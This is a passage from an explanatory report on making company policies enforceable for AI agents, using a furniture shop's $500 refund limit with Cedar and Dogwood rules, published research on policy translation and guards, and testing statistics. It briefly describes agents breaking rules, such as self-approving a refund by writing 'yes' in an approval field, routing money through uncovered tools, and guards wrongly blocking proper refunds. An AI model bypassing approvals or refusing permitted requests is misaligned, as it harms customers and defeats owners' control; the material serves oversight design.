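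NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023, recommends that organisations inventory their AI systems and understand the legal requirements that apply to them. It wasn't written with agents in mind. In February 2026 NIST started a standards initiative for agents and published the draft by Booth and colleagues on identity and authorisation. The draft contains questions for comment and does not yet set out a procedure. Better answers on identity would help a company enforce its rules, but someone would still have to find the rules that apply.

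### The case against more reviews

People who build software have good reasons to dislike approval boards. *Streamlining change approval*, by Google's software delivery research programme DORA, summarises findings from DORA's 2019 report. Teams that needed a board or senior manager outside the team to approve changes tended to deliver more slowly, and the researchers found no evidence that a more formal process was associated with fewer failed changes. DORA's explanation is that teams facing a slow process save up their changes and release them in larger batches, which are riskier.

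An earlier book from the same research, *Accelerate* (2018) by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, concludes more bluntly that external approval is "worse than having no change approval process at all" (quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*).

Reviews can also become a formality. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, analysed more than a million technology changes that a sample of firms made in 2019. Its *Implementing technology change* reports that the firms' change boards approved over 90% of the major changes they examined, and some boards didn't reject any all year. Slow reviews can drive builders away, as in the AWS interviews that Markovic summarises.

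These findings should worry anyone who wants to add six steps before every launch, but they count against a policy review less than they seem to, mainly because the researchers counted a change as failed only if it caused an outage or needed a repair. When the boiler agent pays a refund into a new bank account, nothing crashes, so a review that prevented a hundred such refunds would not lower the failure rate.

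DORA also warns that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications. An outside board reviewing software usually knows less about the code than the team that wrote it, but a finance department reviewing an agent knows something about refunds that the builder doesn't. The company loses that advantage if it sends every agent to a general AI committee, whose members may know no more about refunds than the builder does.

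The evidence on formality is also ambiguous. A board that approves almost everything may be careless, or teams may have fixed or withdrawn their bad proposals before the meeting. The FCA found that 3.8% of major changes led to an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes, even though major changes usually got more scrutiny. Firms blamed the complexity of major changes, and nobody knows how many would have failed without a review. On the other hand, the FCA found that firms whose governance arrangements had been in place for more than a year had proportionally fewer incidents than firms with newer ones, though older arrangements may be more common at better-run firms. DORA's results are also correlations, and companies with unreliable systems may have added approvals in response.

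Counting the rules that a policy review adds to the builder's list is therefore a better way to judge it than counting rejections. The boiler agent's review rejected only the advice on relighting, but it added several rules. If a year of reviews adds none, either the builders already know every rule that applies or the policy owners have stopped reading. IMDA recommends tracking how quickly people approve an agent's actions, since very short times can signal rubber-stamping. A company could also time its policy owners' approvals.

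The objection about delay is harder to answer. DORA found that teams did better when they clearly understood the approval process, so a company can start by publishing the steps and deadlines. But the privacy team has limited time and can't examine every agent that somebody builds in an afternoon.

### Less review for agents that can do less harm

The usual reply is to review agents in proportion to their risk. DORA itself recommends extra scrutiny for high-risk changes and considers it a mistake to treat all changes alike. Bradesco, a Brazilian bank whose chief data officer took part in the AWS interviews, sorts its AI projects by asking whether they use personal data, whether they run live or in batches, and whether a human has to stay involved. The combination of answers determines a project's risk level and controls. MSD divides agents into five levels by how independently they can act.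 The lowest levels go through a light process, the middle ones get an impact assessment, and the highest can also require an architecture review and testing.

A company can save more time by having its policy owners approve a pattern once, in advance. A pattern is a fixed combination of tools, data and controls, and a builder who stays within it can launch the same day. The boiler company might approve a pattern for agents that answer questions from its public help pages but can't open accounts, send email or advise on faults.

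Shorter reviews for agents that fit a pattern could save a lot of staff time. Suppose a company launches 200 agents a year and a full review takes 20 staff hours across all departments. Fully reviewing every agent would take 4,000 hours, or more than two full-time jobs. If 140 of the agents fit a pattern and need one hour each, the total falls to 1,340 hours. Giving one in ten of those 140 a full review as a check would raise the total to only 1,620 hours.

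This is less certain to find the right rules. For example, the sales manager's agent reminds restaurants about unanswered quotes. Bradesco's questions would reveal that it uses customer data and sends messages without a human, but not that some of the restaurants are in a dispute with the company. If the company had a pattern for emails to existing customers, and nobody had told the people who wrote it about disputes, every agent built on it would make the same mistake. Once the legal department adds its rule to the pattern, every builder gets it without asking. So the pattern deserves the most thorough review, including the interviews, even if the agents built on it look harmless.

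Two approved patterns can also break a policy when an agent combines them. One might allow an agent to change customers' details and another to pay small refunds, but an agent that uses both would break the 14-day rule. Approval for each pattern shouldn't count as approval for the combination.

The review is also weaker if the builder answers the risk questions herself, because with a deadline she may decide that a phone number is hardly personal data, or that a colleague who glances at the log once a week counts as a human in the loop. Where possible, the company should set the risk level from the tools and accounts in the register, which are harder to play down. An agent that can pay money or write to customers would then get the longer review however its builder describes it.

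### Whether such reviews reduce violations

The DORA and FCA studies measured delivery speed, failed changes and incidents, but not breaches of company policy, and both concern ordinary software from before companies used AI agents. The official guidance on agents draws on expert judgement and case studies. MSD and Dayos describe how they sort agents or tasks by risk, but they don't compare the number of violations with and without a review. None of this work has measured whether agents break fewer policies after a review like the one described here.

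The case for the review therefore depends on the argument that it can find rules the builder doesn't know. A large company could test how much this helps by randomly assigning new agents to either its ordinary approval process or a review based on their actions. Policy owners who don't know which review each agent had would then examine a sample of what it did. The test would also have to count delays and agents launched without telling anyone, because a strict review could reduce violations among registered agents while leading some builders not to register theirs.

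## How written policies become enforced rules and tests

Once a review has found a rule, someone has to put it in a form that software can apply. For example, a furniture shop that sells online in the United States and Canada might want an agent to handle complaints and pay refunds. The reviewer finds this sentence in the finance handbook: "Refunds above $500 need a manager's approval." Customer service staff understand it, but a payment system can't apply it because it leaves out details that staff fill in without noticing.

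### From a sentence to a structured rule

To write the rule for software, the builder needs answers to at least six questions. Only finance, which owns the policy, can settle them.

| Question | Why it matters | Finance's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does a refund of exactly $500 need approval? | Many refunds are round numbers | No |
| Which dollars? | 600 Canadian dollars are worth less than 500 US dollars | US dollars, at the day's exchange rate |
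| Do split refunds count together? | Two refunds of $300 would each stay below the limit | Yes, if they are for the same order |
| Who is a manager? | The shop has store managers, team managers and an "account manager" who manages nobody | A customer service manager in the staff directory, but not the employee the agent is working for |
| Where does the manager record the approval? | Software can't see a nod across the office | In the refund system, with the order number and amount |
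| How long does an approval last? | The customer may come back weeks later with another complaint | One hour |

The builder can then write the clause as a structured rule, with fields much like those on Koch's form for recording a control:

- **Action:** the agent pays a refund on an order.
- **Condition:** all refunds on that order, including this one and any still in progress, add up to more than US$500.
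- **Requirement:** a customer service manager has approved this amount for this order within the past hour.
- **Otherwise:** the system holds the refund and asks a manager.
- **Evidence:** a log entry with the manager's name, the amount and the time.
- **Owner:** the head of finance.

This is stricter than the handbook, which doesn't mention split refunds or an expiry time. Finance made new policy by answering the questions, and should update the handbook so that employees and the agent follow the same rule.

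### The refund rule in Cedar

AWS developed Cedar, an open-source language for writing policies as code. A Cedar rule defines who may take which action, on what, and under which conditions. AWS uses Cedar in AgentCore Policy, a product that checks an agent's tool calls outside the model. AWS says it chose Cedar because people can read the rules and software can analyse them.

This rule covers refunds that need no approval:

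```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"PayRefund",
  resource
)
when { context.orderTotalCents <= 50000 };
```

"Principal" is whoever makes the request and "resource" is what the request affects. The rule leaves both open, so it applies to every user and every order. The refund system calculates the order total in US cents and supplies it with each request. Cedar denies any action that no rule permits, so the builder doesn't need a rule to forbid larger refunds. A "forbid" rule, such as one that stops refunds to an account under investigation, overrides every "permit" rule.

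Even a rule this short is easy to get wrong. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the requirement that refunds be "limited to $500 or less", but the Cedar rule beneath it permits only amounts below 500, so software applying it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. The rule is valid Cedar, and someone reading it quickly may not notice the missing equals sign.

### Approvals and split refunds

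For larger refunds, the approval has to come from somewhere the agent can't write to. If the refund tool just had a field called "approved" that required the value "yes", the agent would fill in that field itself, and it could write "yes" because a customer claimed to have spoken to a manager.

Ordinary Cedar rules look at one request at a time, so they can't check whether a manager approved the refund earlier. In the summer of 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose rules can also use a record of the agent's earlier actions. The following rule adapts the example of a share sale in AWS's *Temporal policies*:

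```
permit (
  principal,
  action == Action::"PayRefund",
  resource
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h Action::"ApproveRefund"::response{
    input.order: context.input.order,
    input.amountCents: context.input.amountCents,
    output.approved: true
  }
};
```

The rule permits a refund if, within the past hour, the approval tool returned "approved" for the same order and amount. The approval tool must ask a manager, check that person against the staff directory and return the answer. The rule can't verify that the tool does this properly.

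As written, the rule would also let the agent pay the same $700 twice within the hour, because an approval still counts after the agent has used it. The refund system could prevent this by marking each approval as used.

Dogwood can also keep running totals, but only within one session (a series of related requests) and over at most the past 24 hours. If a customer got $300 on Monday and asked for another $300 on Thursday, the total would start again from zero. To catch split refunds like this, the first rule uses an order total from the refund system, whose records include last week's refunds.

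The total has to include refunds that are still in progress. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes an agent requesting three $2,000 transfers at once, under a cap of $5,000. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has finished, while a version that differs by one word, and adds up requested transfers, denies the third. A person paying refunds by hand would rarely expose this mistake, but agents often make several tool calls at once.

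Cedar's formal analysis tools can't examine rules that use an agent's history. According to InfoQ, this is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language.

### Clauses that resist a formal rule

Software is well suited to enforcing the refund clause because the system can check the amount and the approval before it pays, the limit is a number, and money is hard to get back from a customer. Koch uses similar criteria to decide which rules software should enforce while an agent is working. His counterexample is a requirement that an agent's ranking of suppliers be "fair, explainable, and contestable". Checking a single action can't show whether a ranking is fair, so he assigns that requirement to the design of the ranking, regular audits and human review of exceptions.

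In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) at Carnegie Mellon University went through the policies of three agent tests sentence by sentence to estimate how many of the requirements ordinary program code could enforce.

| Agent | Requirements that code could enforce |
|---|---|
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | 42 of 51 |
| Voice assistant in a car | 17 of 18 |
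| Medical records assistant | 34 of 57 |

Of the requirements, 93 (74%) were enforceable. Most of these, 88, needed only simple measures, such as checking a tool's inputs or showing a fixed confirmation question. The other five needed a record of earlier actions or of where information had come from.

Most of the remaining requirements were rules about tone, bans on making things up, instructions to go through a conversation in a set order, or rules that depend on common sense. One τ²-bench rule, for example, forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A program could block compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation", but it would then turn away a customer who writes "I want my money back". The alternatives are to have a second model judge each conversation, though it will sometimes be wrong, or to let only people offer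 compensation.

The 74% may not apply to a real company's handbook. These policies were for agents with narrow tasks, and language models wrote the medical one because that test had no safety policy. Many policies contain even less that software can enforce. Hong and colleagues also reviewed 80 tests of agents' security and safety and found that 85% stated no requirement precise enough to verify. Some only told the agent to refuse anything "unsafe".

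When the enforceable rules were only in the prompt, agents broke them in 20% to 78% of tasks. Enforcing the rules in code eliminated a large class of these violations, and agents completed as many tasks as before or more. The researchers suggest this is because a blocked agent gets a clear error message and can try something else. This is more encouraging than the result for Skilder's refund guard, which blocked every early refund but did not make agents better at the whole task.

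### Translating policies automatically

A company with hundreds of policy clauses would like a language model to translate them into enforceable rules. Researchers have published several methods for doing this, and each method's starting material limits the rules it can find.

Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, start from product requirements, technical designs and prompts in the source code, all of which development teams already write. A language model picks out the sentences that set limits and sorts them into acceptable and unacceptable inputs and outputs. A second model checks the result. The method then adds examples and turns everything into a prompt for another model, which allows or blocks each message while the application runs. The policy is therefore enforced through written instructions that a model interprets, not through a formal rule.

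Kholkar and Ahuja tested rule extraction on two internal applications, one for human resources and one for security operations, and compared the results with lists written by security engineers. The best model, OpenAI's o1, found 53% of the requirements for the first application and 19% for the second. The other three models found between 3% and 18%. In a separate enforcement test, GPT-4o classified 68% to 73% of messages correctly. Kholkar and Ahuja consider this kind of classifier useful as a first line of defence, with people reviewing doubtful cases. A payment system would be a better way to enforce a $500 limit, because it can check the amount exactly.

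Newer models would probably find more of the requirements in the documents, but not those the documents omit. The furniture shop's design document might say that the agent "can pay refunds for damaged goods" without mentioning the limit, because the developers hadn't heard of it. The method would then classify a $900 refund for a broken wardrobe as acceptable. A security engineer reviewing the draft could add the limit only if she knew about it.

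Policy-to-Tests starts from the policies themselves. Datla, Vurity and colleagues (2025), in *Executable Governance for AI*, applied it to public documents, including parts of the EU AI Act, the HIPAA privacy rule and Microsoft's standard for responsible AI. The method works in several steps:

1. It splits the document into paragraphs and looks for wording that signals a duty or a ban.
2. A language model turns each such passage into one or more rules, with separate fields for whom the rule applies to, its conditions, its exceptions and what it requires.
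3. Another model looks for gaps and contradictions, and a third makes small repairs.
4. Software merges duplicates.
5. A model decides whether each rule has a clear pass or fail, and what evidence would show it, such as a log or a setting.
6. For some rules, a model writes example requests that should pass and others designed to provoke a violation.

Processing the documents produced 427 rules, of which 59% were testable. The share ranged from 33% for the AI Act to 86% for the HIPAA rule, probably because HIPAA spells out in detail what organisations may do with health data. The processing cost about $20 in total, while experienced people need five to eight minutes per rule.

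The method found a rule in 55% to 76% of the passages that human reviewers had marked as containing one, depending on the document. In the rules it found, it sometimes dropped qualifiers, lost track of exceptions within exceptions, and blurred the difference between "may", "should" and "shall". Company policies often use such wording. For example, if the handbook exempts customers whom the shop charged twice, unless they paid by gift card, a translation that drops the last condition would look complete but would wrongly exempt those who paid by gift card.

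A company could give this method its own handbook, so the input would include the $500 limit. The input would still lack the rule in last year's email from finance and any unwritten customs.

The most formal method comes from the security company Sondera. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, give a language model the agent's system prompt, tool descriptions and the company's policy documents, and have it write Cedar rules. Ordinary software then checks the draft for code errors, fields that the tools don't have, contradictions, and rules that can have no effect. Two language-model calls also compare the rules with the original text. The model revises its draft until the rules pass both checks.

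Mondl and colleagues tested their method on the 88-rule medical records policy from Hong and colleagues' study. Hong and colleagues had written checks for 23 of the rules by hand, and Mondl and colleagues report that their method covered substantially more. It left out the clauses on tone and clinical reasoning, and most of those on how the agent should present private information, because no Cedar condition could express them.

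Mondl and colleagues tested the rules by replaying recorded runs and counting how many the rules would have stopped. The rules stopped 94% to 100% of ordinary runs in which the agent tried to change a record. The researchers present this high rate as a sign of broad coverage, but a hospital would want to know why the rules blocked almost every update. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get the user's confirmation before any change. If the agents had skipped that step, the blocks were correct. A live agent could have responded to a block by asking for confirmation and continuing, but a recorded run can't change, and the researchers did not measure how many tasks agents could still complete. They warn that developers switch off protections that are too strict.

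### What formal verification proves

A company can place too much confidence in such methods when they are described as "verified." Formal verification uses logic to prove that a written rule has a certain property for every possible request, which no number of tests can do. For example, it could prove that the furniture shop's first rule never permits a refund when the order total exceeds 50,000 cents.

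That proof would not show that finance's limit is $500, that the total includes refunds in progress, or that the exchange rate is today's. AWS's rule with the missing equals sign does not match the rule in the sentence above it, but it would pass every check that Sondera's first critic makes, because it is well-formed, consistent and has an effect.

The proof also doesn't cover the facts supplied to a rule. In Sondera's confirmation rule, Cedar checks a single yes-or-no value. Separate code sets that value by judging from the conversation whether the agent restated the patient's identity and the user agreed. If that code mistook "OK, but what about her allergies?" for agreement, Cedar would allow the change, even though everything proved about the rule would still be true.

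Sondera's second critic does compare meanings, but it and the model that writes the rules are both language models from Google's Gemini family, so they may misread a clause in the same way. AWS also offers to turn plain English into Cedar and tells users to verify that the result matches their requirements.

The head of finance is the right person to check the translation into Cedar, but she probably doesn't read the language. She can still say whether the system should pay a particular refund, so she can check it using a list of worked examples, which can also serve as tests.

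### A pair of tests for the refund rule

Each clause needs at least one test with a forbidden request and one with a permitted request, and the two should differ in a single fact:

| Test | Refund requested | Approval | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | $500.01 for a damaged table | None | The system holds the refund |
| Permitted | $500.01 for a damaged table | A manager approved this amount for this order ten minutes ago | The system pays the refund |

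The second test is the safe control case, which catches a system that blocks every large refund.

Testing amounts close to the limit reveals more than testing amounts far from it. AWS's sample code tests a refund rule with a $750 request, which the system should deny. A system with the limit wrongly set to $700 would pass that test. The shop should also test a refund of exactly $500 without approval, which finance said the system should pay.

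Finance's other answers suggest more pairs of tests. Two simultaneous $300 refunds on one order test the per-order total, and two on different orders are the control. Other tests could use an approval that is 61 minutes old, an approval from the "account manager", or the same approved refund requested twice. Each test takes a few minutes to write once someone has thought of it.

Cedar always gives the same answer to the same request, so each test needs to run only once for each version of the rule. An agent can respond differently to the same message, so testing the agent takes more work.

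### Testing the agent on a copy of the systems

Even with a correct refund rule in place, the agent may promise the customer a refund before a manager has approved it, give up when the system holds the refund, or use a tool the rule doesn't cover to send a $700 gift card. To find such problems safely, the shop needs to test the agent on a copy of its order and payment systems with invented customers and no real money.

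The copy has to return to the same starting state before every run. Otherwise, if the agent pays $300 on an order in the first run, the second run starts with a different total and tests something else. The clock needs resetting too, because approvals can expire between runs.

Testers, or a language model playing the customer, then send requests written in different ways. One customer reports a cracked table leg and asks for $650 back. Another is furious and threatens a bad review. A third claims that a manager agreed on the phone, and a fourth suggests splitting the amount into two refunds of $325. Requests that the policy permits need the same variety, because an agent that learns to distrust angry customers will refuse some who are owed money.

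A small trial by Datla and colleagues suggests how much the wording of test prompts can matter. They gave an assistant 60 prompts related to three HIPAA rules, of which 20 were plain, 20 disguised the request and 20 combined several elements. Without safeguards, the assistant broke the rules in 2% of the plain cases, 58% of the disguised ones and 42% of the combined ones. A company that had tested only with plain prompts would have concluded that the assistant hardly needed safeguards. With the rules added as a filter on the assistant's answers, the overall rate fell from 34% to 5%. However, the trial didn't measure how often the filter blocked a proper answer, and a language model scored the results.

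### AgentPolicyForge

Writing hundreds of such cases by hand is slow. In *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), Shang, Du and colleagues at AWS AI Labs automated much of the work. They used simulated business applications, each with its own database and tools, and software can reset these applications after every action.

The method starts with templates such as "Each [operation] must not exceed [limit]". Software fills in a template using the application's tools, producing a rule such as "Each transfer must not exceed $500", and attaches a check that compares the amount with the limit. A language model then writes a request that should lead to a violation, or one that should not. An agent that hasn't seen the policy responds with tool calls, and the system carries them out and records what happens. Labels depend on what the agent did, which may differ from what the request was meant to cause. A language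 model and the attached check both judge each case, and a person reviews the cases for the final test.

The templates cover ten kinds of policy, including limits on amounts, forbidden hours, backdated entries and access to other people's records. In every violation the agent uses a tool it is allowed to use, so a list of forbidden tools would not catch any of them.

Shang and colleagues also used such cases to train a guard, a small language model that reads the policy and decides whether to block a tool call. The main test had 535 violating cases and 535 permitted ones.

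| Set-up | Violating cases in which a forbidden action went through | Permitted cases refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without the policy | 98.5% | 0% |
| Agent with the policy in its prompt | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| Trained guard | 8.2% | 7.5% |
| Trained guard, if it blocks everything it flags as doubtful | 3.0% | 12.5% |

The guard did better than the prompt on both measures, but still let through about one violation in twelve. The last row shows the usual trade-off, with fewer violations and more wrongful refusals. The guard also did poorly on recorded runs from another test, where it blocked 12 of 18 compliant runs. Those runs had about 15 tool calls each, and a single false alarm was enough for a run to count as blocked.

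One of the ten kinds of policy, like the refund clause, requires approval for amounts above a limit. But its check only tests whether the approval field contains a value, so an agent could pass by writing "yes" there itself. Shang and colleagues acknowledge this, and a company that borrows the template would need to replace the check with one that confirms a real approval. The method also covers only violations that are visible in a single tool call, so it wouldn't test split refunds.

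The researchers recommend using executable checks directly where complete ones exist, and offer the trained guard for policies that nobody has turned into code. They don't claim that the guard is better than code. The two ways of judging can disagree. In the released training data, the language model and the attached checks both gave a definite verdict on 1,095 actions that the checks classed as violations, and the model accepted 180 of them. Nobody has settled which was right in every case.

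### Three measures

The violation rate is the share of forbidden cases in which the agent breaks the rule. The wrongful refusal rate is the share of permitted cases in which the agent or a check refuses.

The third measure is task success without violation, the share of all runs in which the agent reaches the right result without breaking any listed rule. It catches an agent that follows the rule and doesn't refuse the request, but refunds the wrong order. Shang and colleagues' test didn't measure this, since a permitted action that gets past the guard may still not finish the task. A company that wants consistent results can also measure how often an agent succeeds in all of several attempts, as pass^4 does.

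Forbidden requests usually make up a much larger share of a test set than of the requests a company receives, so in daily use more of the guard's blocks will be mistakes. Suppose the furniture shop gets 10,000 refund requests a year, of which 100 break a rule. The trained guard misses 8.2% of violations and blocks 7.5% of proper requests, so it would stop 92 violations and let about eight through, but it would also block about 740 proper refunds. Almost nine out of ten blocks would be mistakes. Everyday requests may be easier to judge than the test cases, which would reduce the number of mistaken blocks, but the shop should still plan for somebody to help the customers affected.

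### What 60 clean tests show

If the agent handles 60 forbidden requests without a violation, its true violation rate could still be about 5%. Suppose the true rate is *p* and the tests are independent. The chance of seeing no violation in 60 tests is (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

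A common shortcut is to divide three by the number of tests, which gives 3/60, or 5%. If the shop receives 40 requests a day for refunds that need approval, that rate would mean two violations a day. An agent with a true rate of 1% would pass all 60 tests more than half the time, so a clean result hardly distinguishes it from an agent that never violates the policy.

Ruling out lower violation rates takes many more tests. The shop would need 299 tests without a violation to rule out a rate of 1% or more, and 2,995 to rule out 0.1% or more. For a serious rule, enforcing the limit in the payment system therefore takes much less work than showing through tests that the agent stays within it.

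The calculation assumes the tests are independent, but they often aren't. Sixty tests might be 15 situations run four times each. If the agent behaves the same way in all four runs of each situation, the shop has in effect run only 15 tests, and the true rate could be as high as 18%. Repeated runs show whether the agent is consistent, but new situations add more information about the overall rate. Shang and colleagues faced the same problem because their 1,070 main test cases came from only 187 simulated applications. When they estimated the uncertainty of one comparison, they also resampled whole applications instead of single cases.

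The 5% figure also applies only to requests like those in the test. If real customers are more inventive than the testers, the true rate may be higher. And if the builder changes the prompt after a failure and repeats the same 60 tests, a clean result is partly due to her fixing those particular cases. She should set some cases aside for the final test.

### A trial in which the agent only proposes

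After testing on the copy, the shop can give the agent real requests without letting it act. The agent reads each complaint and proposes a refund, and the shop records the proposal. An employee handles the complaint as usual, ideally before seeing the proposal, and somebody then compares the two decisions.

AWS says its product's LOG_ONLY mode evaluates each action against the rules and logs the decision without enforcing it. Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* shows a test in which a $2,000 refund went through even though the rule should have denied it. The mode is useful for trying out a new rule on the copy, or for an agent that can't pay anything yet. On the live system, the shop would pay refunds that the rule should deny, so it has to remove the agent's permission to pay before running a trial there.

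Because the agent's refunds aren't issued in such a trial, it can't show how customers would react to them or what the refund system would return, so problems in later steps stay hidden. The trial also has to last long enough to include rare cases, such as a customer who comes back a month later.

Its main advantage is that it can reveal rules nobody has listed. For example, the shop's finance team may refund only to the card the customer paid with, to prevent money laundering. If the review misses this rule, the builder writes no code or test for it. An agent that sends $200 to a different card then passes every test, and running 3,000 of them instead of 60 would make the shop more confident without revealing the problem. Wu and Gong's Sentinel has a similar limit, since it can't catch a violation when its records lack the deciding fact.

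A finance employee who reads the proposed refunds works without such a list. She sees $200 going to an unfamiliar card and asks why. The shop could have each policy owner read 50 proposals and mark any they would not have made themselves, even if no written rule forbids them. This takes an hour or two per department and works only if the owners read the proposals.
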